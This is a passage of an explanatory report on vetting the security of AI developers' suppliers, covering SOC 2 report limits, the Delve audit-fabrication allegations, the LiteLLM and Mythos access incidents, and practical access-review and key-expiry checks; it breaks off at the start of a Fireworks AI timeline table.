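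A SOC 2 examination normally covers a particular system, not a whole company. The labeling firm's report may cover the website where contractors grade answers but leave out the shared drive where project managers keep the guides. Scope can also vary between one company's products, so a buyer has to look up the product it uses. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) listed six of the company's eight enterprise products as in scope for all three audit programs (SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and a privacy standard, ISO 27701), while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence were in scope for only two.

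A SOC 2 report is also limited to particular categories. ANS's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from a British cloud company, covers only security. ATPI's *Type 2 SOC 2* (2025), from a travel-management company, covers security and availability. A developer worried about secret documents should look for a report that covers confidentiality, which includes how the supplier disposes of confidential material.

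The auditor of ANS examined a full year, from August 2024 through July 2025, while ATPI's auditor examined three months, from December 2024 through February 2025. In three months, a quarterly check of accounts happens only once, and an annual one may not happen at all. A customer who read ATPI's report in August 2025 would have had no evidence about the previous five months. Suppliers often fill such gaps with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed, but no auditor tests that statement.

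**Sub-suppliers.** Suppose the labeling firm rents its machines from a cloud provider. Under the "inclusive" method, the auditor also examines the provider's relevant controls. Under the "carve-out" method, the report only describes what the provider does and which controls the labeling firm assumes the provider has. Compass IT Compliance's *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports* calls carve-outs by far the more common choice, since they need no cooperation from the sub-supplier. With a carve-out, the reader has to get evidence about the provider elsewhere, usually from the provider's own report.

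**Controls left to the customer.** Reports also list what the customer must do for the supplier's controls to work, which accountants call "complementary user entity controls". The labeling firm's list might include telling the firm when a developer's employee no longer needs access, limiting which documents project managers upload, and replacing shared keys on a schedule. If nobody at the developer does these things, the auditor's opinion doesn't hold for that customer, even if the supplier does its own part well. Someone at the developer should assign each item to a named person. In the Fireworks case, Cursor's old session records and the credentials in them were also the customer's responsibility.

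An exception is a test in which the control did not work as described. An auditor can give an unqualified opinion despite several exceptions, so the reader has to read the test results. Suppose the auditor checked 25 people who had left the labeling firm and found that two still had working accounts more than a week later. That is 8 percent of the sample, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 26 percent. If 300 contractors left that year, between 3 and 78 of them may have kept their access that long.

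Open Exam Prep's *17.4 Service Organization Exceptions and User Controls*, a study guide for accountants, recommends weighing an exception by factors including its nature, cause, frequency and severity, and warns against treating management's response as an automatic fix. If management writes that it has closed both accounts and retrained staff, the developer still doesn't know whether anyone used the accounts before they were closed, which the login records would show.

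### Who signed it

The supplier pays for its own SOC 2 report, and some suppliers want the cheapest and quickest one. In February 2026, the Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* reported that dozens of software companies now sell tools for SOC 2 work. Some promise results in weeks or even hours, and some refer their clients to accounting firms. The tools can pull evidence directly from a client's systems, where an auditor might otherwise collect dozens of screenshots. But auditors quoted in the article complain of template reports that differ only in the client's logo, and the article warns that a rushed examiner may simply take the client's word. These auditors compete with the cheaper firms, so they have a commercial reason to complain. The AICPA has also announced, in *System and Organization Controls*, that it is looking into anonymous allegations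 about one compliance vendor.

In May 2026 the AICPA issued guidance on SOC 2 engagements for peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work. Reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare several of a firm's SOC 2 engagements, often about five. Engagements with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests do not meet professional standards, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. A developer with many suppliers probably already holds several reports from the same accounting firm and can compare them in the same way in an afternoon.

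The February article points out that the word "compliance" never appears in a SOC 2 examination. A supplier that advertises "SOC 2 compliance", as Fireworks AI did, hasn't disclosed the type of report, the period and categories it covers, or the auditor's opinion. Those details are in the report itself, which the AICPA restricts to readers who know the system, including current and prospective customers. A developer should ask for the whole report and record a refusal as an audit finding.

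### Penetration tests, raw records and live tests

Penetration testers try to defeat a supplier's controls instead of reading about them. If they get in, they have shown that a weakness can be exploited, but a failed attempt is much harder to interpret. The supplier may be secure, or the testers may have had three days, no login and permission to attack only the public website. Suppliers often share a one-page summary, which doesn't help the developer tell these cases apart. The developer needs the dates, the systems in scope, the access the testers started with, the findings by severity, and proof that someone retested the repairs.

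There is no settled standard for how aggressively testers should attack when the target is an AI company, so for now a developer that orders a test of a data vendor or hosting firm has to write its own criteria. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and research. The experts ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming (simulated attacks that imitate a serious adversary) as the second most cost-effective priority, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems as the seventh most important. Three of the paper's researchers work for Irregular, a company that sells both red-teaming and audits. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias.

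Reviewing raw records is more tedious but often more informative. The examiner asks for a full export of accounts, permissions, settings or logs and reads it. The main danger is an incomplete export. An administrator who filters for "active employees" will leave out contractors and the accounts that programs use, perhaps without noticing. An examiner can guard against this by watching the administrator run the export and then comparing the number of records with another source. If the supplier pays for 340 seats in its chat service and the export has 290 accounts, the difference needs to be explained.

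Records can also be accurate but misleading. A log may show that an administrator disabled an account at 10:00, although a session that was already open kept working until evening. An examiner can check for this by logging in with a test account, asking the supplier to disable it, and seeing whether the open session still works. This test covers only one account on one day, and staff may act more slowly when no customer is watching, so the examiner should compare the result with the dates when real people left and their accounts were disabled. Live tests carry some risk to the supplier's other customers, so both sides need to agree beforehand on which systems the examiner may test.

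### How large a sample has to be

Auditors rarely check every record. CompliancePoint's *SOC 2 Report Quality* gives a sample of 25 access reviews as an example of clear wording in a Type 2 report. This check tests whether the supplier carried out its reviews, not whether the user accounts themselves are in order. Whether a sample of 25 is large enough to find faults depends on how common they are.

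If a share *p* of accounts is faulty and an auditor picks *n* accounts at random, the chance that all *n* are fine is about (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one faulty account is therefore about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 5 percent of accounts are faulty and the auditor checks 59, that chance is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 95 percent.

| Share of accounts that are faulty | Chance that a sample of 25 finds one | Chance that a sample of 59 finds one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
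|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 12% | 26% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 6% | 2,995 |

For small shares, the last column is roughly 3 divided by the share. The formula applies when the supplier has far more accounts than the auditor checks. At a supplier with only 200 accounts, 10 of them faulty, a sample of 59 would find at least one of the faulty accounts about 97 percent of the time.

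If exactly one of the 200 accounts is faulty, a sample of 25 has a 12.5 percent chance (25/200) of including it. To reach 95 percent, the auditor would have to check 190 accounts, and checking all 200 would take little more work. This case matters most for theft because an intruder needs only one working account.

By the same arithmetic, if an auditor checks 25 accounts and finds nothing wrong, the true share of faulty accounts could still be as high as 11 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At a supplier with 2,000 accounts, that would be more than 200 faulty ones. All of these figures assume that the auditor would recognize a fault on sight and chose the accounts at random, so they are meaningless if the supplier chose them.

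Auditors can improve the odds by sampling where faults are likely. If 20 of the 200 accounts belong to contractors whose projects have ended, checking all 20 takes less work than a random sample of 25 and is more likely to find an account that should be closed. But this works only for faults that the auditor expects.

Rare faults are better found by checking every record by machine. Once the examiner has a full export, a short program can go through 2,000 accounts in seconds and list every one that has no second login step, has been idle for 90 days, or has no match in the supplier's staff records. Someone then has to review the listed accounts, since some will have a good explanation. The program finds only the faults that somebody has written a rule for. It would not list the account of a current employee who left the developer's project in March but can still open its files, if the account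 has a second login step and is used daily. For the few accounts that can reach the most valuable material, the examiner still has to ask a manager what each one is for.

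## False certificates and the record of paper-based reviews

Sample sizes matter only if an auditor took a sample. In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American startup that sells compliance software, of giving hundreds of customers SOC 2 reports whose conclusions Delve had written before anyone looked at the evidence. Delve denied the accusation.

MIT dropouts Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023. The company went through Y Combinator, a program that funds and advises startups, and raised $32 million in July 2025. Inc. puts its value at $300 million. Delve's selling point was its promise to get customers through an audit in days instead of months. Software would gather the evidence, and an outside accounting firm would sign the report.

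### The leaked reports

In late December 2025, a few hundred Delve customers received an anonymous email. It said that a spreadsheet with links to their audit reports was public, and that Delve was producing the reports itself. Kaushik told customers that human error had exposed the spreadsheet, that the linked reports were drafts, and that the email's claims were false. Employees of several customers then compared notes and analyzed copies of the files. One of them published the results in *Delve* (2026) under the name DeepDelver.

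The main method was a text search. The 575 leaked files comprised 81 ISO 27001 forms and 494 SOC 2 reports, 259 of them Type 2. One sentence about security software on laptops appeared in 493 of the 494 reports, and an ungrammatical sentence about company policies appeared in 492. Both sentences come from the system description, which the supplier writes. DeepDelver concedes that other compliance companies also help customers write this part. According to Inc., Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, which is a plausible explanation for those in the system descriptions.

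That answer is much weaker for the auditor's part of the report. An auditor has to design the tests and draw the conclusions independently, but DeepDelver found the same tests and conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports, including the same missing verb. Every report said that the auditor could not test the same four controls because nothing had happened to trigger them. According to the reports, no firm had had a security incident, made a significant staff change or lost a customer. The fourth control was about insurance, but its conclusion said that there had been no cyber incidents.

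If each firm had only a 5 percent chance of losing a customer during the three months these reports covered, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be 0.95^259, or about 1 in 600,000. Some startups have few customers to lose, but even at 1 percent each, the chance would be only 7 percent. This calculation covers only one of the four coincidences.

Some drafts in the files also contained the auditor's favorable opinion before the customer had filled in the highlighted spaces for a company description, a network diagram and a signature. Other drafts look like the output of a program, because random letters that somebody had typed into the spreadsheet as a company name also appeared in the matching report. One report had one accounting firm's name on its cover and another firm's license number inside.

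DeepDelver also compared 322 public "trust pages", on which Delve's customers advertised their security. The pages of 321 customers listed the same 51 controls, and the other had some extra privacy controls. This count is easier to check than the others because the pages were public. The identical lists could still be accurate, since 321 firms could all have the same 51 controls. The evidence that pages were false comes from DeepDelver's own employer, which could publish a complete page before doing any of the work. Its page claimed a penetration test when the company had only run an automated scan.

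The evidence has some weaknesses. The counts are of draft reports, though DeepDelver shows that the final reports of two companies, Ziina and Cluely, matched their drafts apart from a signature, and says the same is true of the rest. The files seem to include test documents and repeated attempts, so 494 is not a count of deceived customers. The author is anonymous and openly hostile to Delve, but also admits that their own company adopted minutes of a board meeting that never took place, and people don't usually invent such admissions. At least one Delve customer, Lovable, got a report from the auditor Prescient Assurance with tests and conclusions specific to Lovable, though the system description was still Delve's template.

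Some retellings make broader claims than DeepDelver's original account. WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software, says in *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* that the random letters appeared as test data for 259 companies. DeepDelver describes them in only a few test entries.

### Delve's denial and what others have established

Delve's main defense, as WeMoral quotes it, is that it only runs a software platform and that independent, licensed auditors issue all final reports and opinions. If so, the drafts were just starting points. The dispute depends on what the auditors did between receiving a draft and signing it. The auditors' working papers should show which records they examined and when, and would be much better evidence than the reports' wording.

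In a video on April 3, the founders called the accusations a "targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper. Kaushik said the posts mixed fabricated claims with cherry-picked screenshots and data taken out of context. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and independent penetration tests, TechInformed reports. A new audit could assess a customer's current security but could not show whether anybody checked it the first time.

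Y Combinator removed Delve from its public list of companies around the same time. Kocalar said the two had "parted ways", according to Observatorio Global's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, reportedly wrote that it had asked Delve to leave because founders have to be able to trust each other. By then Delve had also been accused of selling another Y Combinator company's open-source program as its own work. The quoted message includes no judgment of the audit reports, so the expulsion doesn't confirm that they were false. The departure of customers such as Lovable and Wispr Flow doesn't confirm it either, because they had good reason to leave whether or not the accusations were true.

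Several lawsuits name Delve. ComplianceHub (2026), a blog that worked from court dockets, describes some of them. The broadest of these is a proposed class action in Texas against Delve, Mercor and the company behind LiteLLM, a software library that Mercor used. The complaint alleges at least 494 fabricated reports, the same number as in DeepDelver's post, so the figure should not count as separate confirmation. WeMoral lists another class action, filed in California on April 21, over "sham security audits". Bloomberg Law describes a suit by five workers and job applicants that treats Delve as one of Mercor's vendors, but ComplianceHub says that Mercor was never a Delve customer. When ComplianceHub wrote about the first suits in April, the allegations were unproven and no court had found any defendant liable.

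In May 2026, the accounting profession issued guidance on identical SOC 2 reports for the accountants who inspect other firms. The guidance does not name Delve. The Journal of Accountancy reported that, from June 1, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming inspections at firms that do SOC 2 work. A firm that fails an inspection may have to change its quality procedures or let an outsider review its completed work. These inspections cover accounting firms but not software companies that draft reports for them.

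Oliver, a certified accountant, comments on the affair in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* and asks who is responsible for catching false reports about private companies. State boards oversee individual accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) becomes involved when public companies are affected. Even then, enforcement can be slow. The SEC eventually charged the audit firm BF Borgers with fabricating audit documents that affected more than 1,500 filings. Inspectors of public-company auditors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 BF Borgers audits they examined, but Oliver says the firm faced minimal consequences for years.

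### Would a sound report have protected LiteLLM?

LiteLLM is a widely used free library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models through one interface. In March 2026, attackers used stolen publishing credentials to release versions that collected passwords and keys from the machines that installed them. The data vendor Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

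On March 25, LiteLLM's website still advertised SOC 2 and ISO 27001 certification. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project hit by malware* (2026) reported that LiteLLM had used Delve for both. Five days later, LiteLLM's chief executive announced that the company would seek both certifications again with Vanta, a Delve competitor (Dholakia, *LiteLLM + Vanta*). Digital Today reports that LiteLLM also planned to choose its own independent auditor. Choosing its own auditor is a useful change whatever the truth about Delve, because an auditor who gets a steady flow of clients from one software company has a reason to keep that company happy.

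The Texas complaint treats the switch as an admission that the old certificates were inadequate. The switch could equally have been a business decision, since LiteLLM's customers had read the news and would have doubted any report connected with Delve.

It is tempting to conclude that an honest SOC 2 examination would have prevented the attack. For that to be true, three things would have had to happen:

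1. The examination covered the process for publishing the free library. LiteLLM also sells an enterprise product, and its management could have chosen to describe only the systems behind that.
2. The auditor found the weakness. With the publishing process in scope, an auditor could have asked who held the credentials and whether a release needed a second person's approval. But SOC 2 auditors mostly check records of stated controls. They don't normally try to steal a credential, and they don't inspect each new release for malicious code.
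3. LiteLLM fixed the weakness before March.

If each of these had an independent 50% chance, the examination would have prevented the attack one time in eight. Those odds are invented, but a sound report would have been only one chance to catch the problem. The attack doesn't confirm the accusations against Delve, because companies with properly tested controls also get hacked.

ComplianceHub writes that Mercor relied on LiteLLM's certificates, but offers no evidence that anyone at Mercor read the reports behind them. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's website offered the reports on request under its enterprise plan. Someone who installed the free library could see the certification claim on the website but may not have been able to read the reports.

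### Signs of an empty report

A developer can check for several of the faults DeepDelver alleged. Most could have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to ask the supplier more questions, not proof of fraud.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor's tests and results match those in another firm's report | Search both reports for an unusual sentence from the auditor's section | The firms use the same list of controls, though their results should still differ |
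| There are no exceptions, and nothing ever happened to trigger a control | Ask how many employees and customers left during the period | The firm is small and the period was short |
| The auditor is hard to verify | Look up the firm and compare its license number with the one in the report | The firm is new |
| The description doesn't match the product | Ask an engineer to show three of the systems it mentions | The description is out of date |
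| The report claims more categories than the auditor tested | Count the categories that have tests | Someone made a drafting error |
| The evidence could not support the test | Ask how the auditor confirmed a daily task | The auditor saw records that the report doesn't mention |
| The work was implausibly cheap or fast | Ask for the auditor's engagement letter and the dates of testing | Software did save time |

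A reader can spot two of these signs from a single report. According to DeepDelver, a report for Duos Edge, part of a publicly traded company, listed all five SOC 2 categories as covered but contained tests only for security. A reader could have noticed that in a few minutes. According to Delve's standard Type 2 reports, the auditor had sampled new contractors, but DeepDelver's employer had none. A customer who knew the company could have questioned that.

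Price is a weaker sign of a false certificate. Delve first asked DeepDelver's employer for $15,000 for SOC 2, then settled for $6,000 with ISO 27001 and a penetration test included. ComplianceHub suggests looking closely at any supplier that bought SOC 2, ISO 27001 and a health-privacy certification together for under $15,000 and finished in under 60 days. But suppliers rarely tell customers what they paid, and a high price doesn't guarantee a careful auditor.

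Identical wording is the strongest sign of a fabricated report, but it takes at least two reports to see it. Suppose a developer has 50 suppliers and each has a 2 percent chance of having used the same dishonest report writer. The chance that at least two did is only about 26 percent. Customers can't easily pool their reports, because SOC 2 reports are confidential. The accounting firm and its inspectors can compare many reports, but only if someone decides to. In Delve's case, outsiders could make the comparison only because the drafts leaked.

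A developer with a single report can still ask for the documents behind it, which can reveal a problem without a leak or an on-site visit. DeepDelver says that many customers never read the company's report, but others asked for its penetration test and latest risk assessment. The company could not honestly provide these, and it lost several deals while trying to do the work properly.

Looking up the auditor also takes little effort, but it provides less assurance than one might expect. In March 2026, *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Rubbinaccio, 2026) examined the public inspection records of 261 accounting firms that do SOC 2 work. Rubbinaccio works for Secureframe, which competes with Delve.

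| Inspection record | Firms |
|---|---|
| Passed, with a public result | 193 |
| Result not public | 31 |
| Last inspection old or overdue | 17 |
| Never inspected | 9 |
| Passed with deficiencies | 7 |
| Failed | 4 |

Results are confidential by default, so a hidden result doesn't mean a firm failed, though it is a reason to ask. New firms normally have 18 months to complete their first inspection, and some of the nine may still have been within that limit. Firms missing from the AICPA's search are more worrying, because Rubbinaccio says every firm doing SOC 2 work has to enroll.

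The AICPA now warns inspectors that reading one SOC 2 file is often not enough to detect copied reports. An auditor could have passed an earlier inspection because the one file reviewed looked reasonable, even if the auditor had used the same text for every other client.

### What self-reports disclose

Questionnaires have a similar problem even when the supplier is honest. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, April 2026) examined a form that American state and local governments give to companies selling them AI systems. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, and has 23 open-ended questions about topics such as a system's data, testing and intended use. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public bodies, and two reviewers with expertise in AI read 39 completed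 forms.

Public bodies often wanted the forms to help them assess risk, but vendors often treated them as marketing or a low-risk formality. The answers frequently lacked the detail about design, testing and governance that a buyer would need. Vendors had little to gain from saying more, and they worried about legal risk, competitors and how readers would interpret their answers. The coalition mainly checked whether the forms were complete, not whether the answers were accurate.

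Suppliers have some of the same reasons to be vague in a security questionnaire. They might answer it more fully, though, because it usually goes to one customer in confidence, while many of these forms end up in a public registry. The study also can't show how often answers were false or whether better answers predicted fewer failures. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are useful for starting a conversation, but that buyers also need live questioning, tests or outside evaluation.

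DeepDelver describes a case in which Delve's software gave false answers to customers' security questionnaires. The software answered about 70 percent of the questions from the company's standard policies. Those policies described central management of laptops and a 200-hour penetration test, so its answers listed both, although the company had neither. Employees knew this and sent the answers anyway.

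To find out whether a questionnaire score, security rating or certificate predicts breaches, a researcher would have to record suppliers' results first, count confirmed breaches afterwards, and compare suppliers of similar size and business. Large firms tend to have more certificates and may also attract more attackers, so a simple comparison could make certificates look useless or harmful.

Such a study also has to be large. Suppose uncertified suppliers have a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year and certification halves it. A researcher would need to follow about 2,300 certified and 2,300 uncertified suppliers for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. A developer with 200 suppliers has too few to learn from its own experience whether certificates work.

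### The case for paper reviews

Paper reviews are quick enough to use on every supplier. If a direct test of a supplier takes five working days, testing 200 suppliers would take 1,000 days, or more than four years of one person's time. Spending two hours on each supplier's SOC 2 report would take 50 days. A developer can use the time saved on the few suppliers that have access to model weights or training methods.

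An honest report can also set a minimum standard. DeepDelver estimates that Delve's process took about four hours, plus two for each employee, while doing the work properly took more than 200 hours. Some of that time probably went into documents that did nothing to stop attackers, but a real audit at least forces a small company to find out who has access to what.

A customer learns more when a supplier fails to meet a minimum standard than when it meets one. Suppose, using invented figures, that 2 percent of suppliers will have a breach this year, and that 95 percent of those have a clean report, compared with 98 percent of the others. A clean report then lowers the estimated risk only from 2 to 1.94 percent, while the lack of one raises it to nearly 5 percent. The same pattern holds wherever nearly every supplier has a clean report. A developer in that position should examine suppliers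 without one more closely, and not relax much about the rest.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, a law firm's commentary, defends SOC reports as valuable when auditors do them properly. The firm suspects that the alleged practices are not the norm but admits there is no way to tell how common they are.

Written answers are also useful in a dispute. A supplier that makes a false statement in a questionnaire or a signed SOC 2 statement creates evidence against itself, while a reassurance on a phone call is hard to prove later. DeepDelver advises Delve's customers to put their questions to the company in writing and record any calls. But IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may be legally liable themselves. Even if a developer wins damages from a dishonest supplier, a competitor that obtained a stolen training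 method will still know how it works.

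## Testing who can log in and what they can reach

In an access review, an examiner compares the accounts and keys that a supplier holds with the people and programs that still need them. This is one of the easier direct tests, because the developer issued many of the accounts and can export the list without asking anyone. Accounts inside the supplier's own systems may also give access to the developer's data, and the examiner has to watch the supplier export the list of those.

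A hypothetical labeling firm grades model answers for a developer. The developer's systems list 120 accounts for the firm, but 104 people at the firm work on the project.

### Matching accounts to people

The list of current workers has to come from a source other than the account records, such as payroll. Otherwise, it will match the list of accounts no matter how many people have left. It should include only the people on the project, not everyone at the firm, and both lists should be from the same day.

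Subtracting 104 from 120 suggests 16 surplus accounts. The examiner gets a different answer by matching them one at a time:

| What the examiner finds | Accounts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Account of one current worker | 98 | Keep |
| Second account of a worker who already has one | 3 | Close |
| Account of someone who has left | 11 | Check for late logins, then close |
| Account that several people share | 4 | Close, and give each person their own |
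| Account that a program uses | 3 | Keep, and name a person responsible for it |
| Account that nobody can explain | 1 | Suspend, save its logs and investigate |

Only 98 of the 104 workers have their own account, and the other 22 accounts need an explanation. The remaining six workers have been using shared accounts. If a guide leaks through one of those, the log will show the name "grading-team-2", and the user could be any of the six or a former colleague who remembers the password. After the cleanup the firm has 107 accounts, one for each worker and three for programs.

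Before closing the 11 leavers' accounts, which takes a few minutes, the examiner should compare each person's last day with the account's last login. If someone logged in to two of the accounts after their owners left, the developer has a possible theft to investigate. The examiner should also look for keys the leavers created, because in some systems a key keeps working after its creator's account is closed.

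An unexplained account may be the only visible trace of an intruder. The software library LiteLLM, which attackers had tampered with in March 2026, was attacked again in October. LiteLLM's team then found an unexpected user account with a harmless-looking name in an internal system that was open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The team believes the attacker got into that system and copied engineers' access tokens from its logs. A routine review would have found the account only if the attacker had created it before the review and left it in place.

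### Checking logins and permissions

A stolen password isn't enough to enter an account that also requires a second step, such as a code from a phone or a tap on a physical security key. Security keys are the better choice, since a fake login page can trick a worker into typing a code. Suppose the settings show that 9 of the 98 personal accounts require only a password. After the developer turns on the second step for those nine, the examiner tries every way of logging in with a test account and the correct password, because the setting may cover the website but not the mobile app or an older way of connecting. The examiner should also call the help desk, claim to have lost the phone, and note what proof the staff ask for before they reset the login.

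These checks do not cover access tokens, which a system issues after a login and then accepts in place of later logins. The intruder who reached Vercel through Context.ai appears to have used a stolen token.

Next, the examiner lists what each job requires and compares it with what the accounts can do. Suppose the project has 12 grading guides. The 80 graders need one guide each, the 16 reviewers need three each, and the 8 project managers need all 12. That comes to 80 + 48 + 96 = 224 pairs of a person and a guide. But somebody shared the whole folder with everyone, so all 104 people can open all 12 guides, which makes 1,248 pairs. Restoring the intended access removes 82 percent of the pairs, and everyone keeps the guides they need. Someone who steals a grader's login can then open one guide instead of 12.

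A permission list may not show everything a person can reach, because people may get access through groups that belong to other groups, and some systems hide a file or a model without locking it. The examiner should therefore log in as an ordinary grader and request things that graders should not have, such as another project's guide or a model reserved for other staff. If a request fails only because the examiner doesn't know the right address, the examiner should get it from the developer and try again.

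### Limiting what a stolen key can do

Programs usually log in with keys and can't perform a second login step, so the developer has to limit the key itself, starting with what it can open. People often issue broad keys because they are the quickest to create. Braintrust's warning to customers after its breach covered organization-level keys. According to SecurityWeek, one customer was affected and three more reported suspicious spikes in their use of AI models. A key for a single project with a spending cap would have exposed less. The company that scanned for the key an xAI employee leaked in 2025 told KrebsOnSecurity that it worked with that employee's identity. This helps explain how the key could reach so many private models.

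The security company Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found that 65 percent had leaked credentials on GitHub, according to ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets*. One leaked token gave access to about a thousand private models. Wiz tried to warn every affected company, but half of its warnings didn't get through or got no response. An examiner can search public code for the supplier's keys, send a harmless test warning to the supplier's security address, and time the reply.

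In the example, the developer has issued five keys to the labeling firm. Nobody has used two of them in 90 days, so the developer revokes them. A third key can read and change an entire storage area, although the firm's program only needs to read one folder of answers. The developer replaces it with a key that can only read that folder.

The developer can also make a key work only from listed network addresses, such as those of the supplier's servers. The examiner tests this by trying the key from a phone's connection, where it should fail. The limit stops a thief who copies the key to another machine, but not an intruder working from inside the supplier's servers.

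An expiry date limits how long a stolen key is useful. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two keys that Wiz traced after thieves took them during a wave of attacks on AI hosting platforms in October 2026. Someone first used each key 30 minutes after the theft, testing it with a single request. The first key was then used for 14 to 120 requests a day, probably to check that it still worked. Heavy use began on the fourth day, with about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The second key turned up after seven days in what looked like a pool of keys for resale. The charges for both keys totaled more than $100,000 at list prices.

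A one-day key would have expired before the heavy use in either case, but a 30-day key probably would not have. If a 30-day key is stolen at a random point in its life, it has a 13 percent chance (4/30) of expiring within four days and a 23 percent chance of expiring within seven. Monthly expiry is still worth having because stolen credentials circulate for a long time. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes groups in 2026 using credentials that others had stolen months earlier. The xAI key worked for at least 59 days after the first warning, and a 30-day limit would have disabled it by April 1.

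Key expiry protects better against resale than against espionage, since a thief who wants documents can copy them in the first hour. Very short-lived keys also have to be issued by a program, because replacing even the labeling firm's three remaining keys every day would take 1,095 replacements a year. Anyone who takes over that program can issue keys to themselves. Developers should check powerful, long-lived keys most carefully. Before the March attack on LiteLLM, for example, a compromised step in its build process could read long-lived credentials for publishing releases.

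### Setting off the alarm on purpose

The last step is to misuse a credential and see who notices. With written permission, the examiner takes one of the supplier's valid keys, connects from an unfamiliar network at night, and copies several thousand dummy files. The examiner records when an alert fired, when a person read it, and when the key stopped working. If the alert fires after four minutes but nobody disables the key for nine hours, a thief copying at 100 megabits per second could take about 400 gigabytes.

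The examiner must use a valid key for this test. Trying wrong passwords will probably set off an alert, but it doesn't show whether a thief with the right password would set one off too.

Many alerts depend on volume, and a patient thief can stay below the threshold. If a key normally reads 400 files a day and the alert is set at 2,000, a thief can take another 1,500 a day unnoticed and copy a store of 40,000 files in 27 days. A key that expires after a week would limit the thief to 10,500 files at that rate.

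Alerts for unfamiliar networks work sooner than alerts for high volume. With the first key that Wiz traced, a volume alert might not have fired until the fourth day. The single test request came from a home internet address, so it could have triggered a network alert within half an hour of the theft. The second key had restrictions of some kind, yet one address made about 1.7 million requests with it in 13 hours, and more than a million succeeded. The examiner should therefore try to bypass each restriction, not just read it in the settings.

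### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of companies, including Apple, Cisco and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix their own systems first. On April 21, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since, though not for cybersecurity (Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and a person familiar with the matter. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account.

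Anthropic said it was investigating a report of "unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign of a breach outside the vendor's environment or a compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

The group reportedly combined a contractor's access with a guess at the model's address. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* reports that the group gathered information about unreleased models and based its "educated guess" on how Anthropic had named the addresses of other models. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, traces the group's knowledge of this naming pattern to information other hackers took from the data vendor Mercor. If this is right, a leak at one supplier helped outsiders misuse access at another,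 though Mercor may never have had access to Mythos.

Accounts differ on what the contractor did. Fortune reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic. The Next Web says only that someone employed at a contractor appears to have helped, at least in part. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says the worker got in first and then let in colleagues, and that the breach may have exposed other Anthropic models. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview*, a security vendor's post, refers to compromised contractor credentials, which suggests that the contractor may have been a victim. A security executive quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* said that changing a model's name was reportedly enough to gain access.

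These differences affect which check could have caught the problem:

| If this version is right | The most useful check |
|---|---|
| A contractor misused access from work | Request the restricted model from an ordinary contractor account |
| Someone stole a contractor's credentials | Test the second login step and the network limits |
| A worker let colleagues in | Look for one account in use from several places |

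In the first version, matching accounts to the staff list would have found nothing, because the contractor was a current worker with a proper account. The account could reach more than the contractor's task required. A hard-to-guess address only delays people who don't know it, so the system also has to check whether each account is allowed to use the model. Testing this takes minutes, and a developer can repeat the test at every supplier on the day it launches a restricted model.

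An alert might also have shortened the two weeks of use. Tom's Hardware reports that the group stuck to simple tasks, such as creating websites, to avoid detection. Monitoring for dangerous requests would miss these tasks. But Anthropic had approved only a short list of organizations, so it could have treated any request from an account outside the list as suspicious.

The access became public because Bloomberg's source disclosed it. Anthropic's statement did not say whether its monitoring had detected anything before then. According to Fortune, Bloomberg also reported that the group still had access at the time. Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation, and there seems to be no public information on whether anyone had audited the supplier's environment.

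### The Fireworks AI case

Two intrusions at Fireworks AI in October 2026 led three of its more than 10,000 customers (Uber, Notion and Cursor) to issue breach notices. The dates below come mainly from *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which compares the companies' own notices.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
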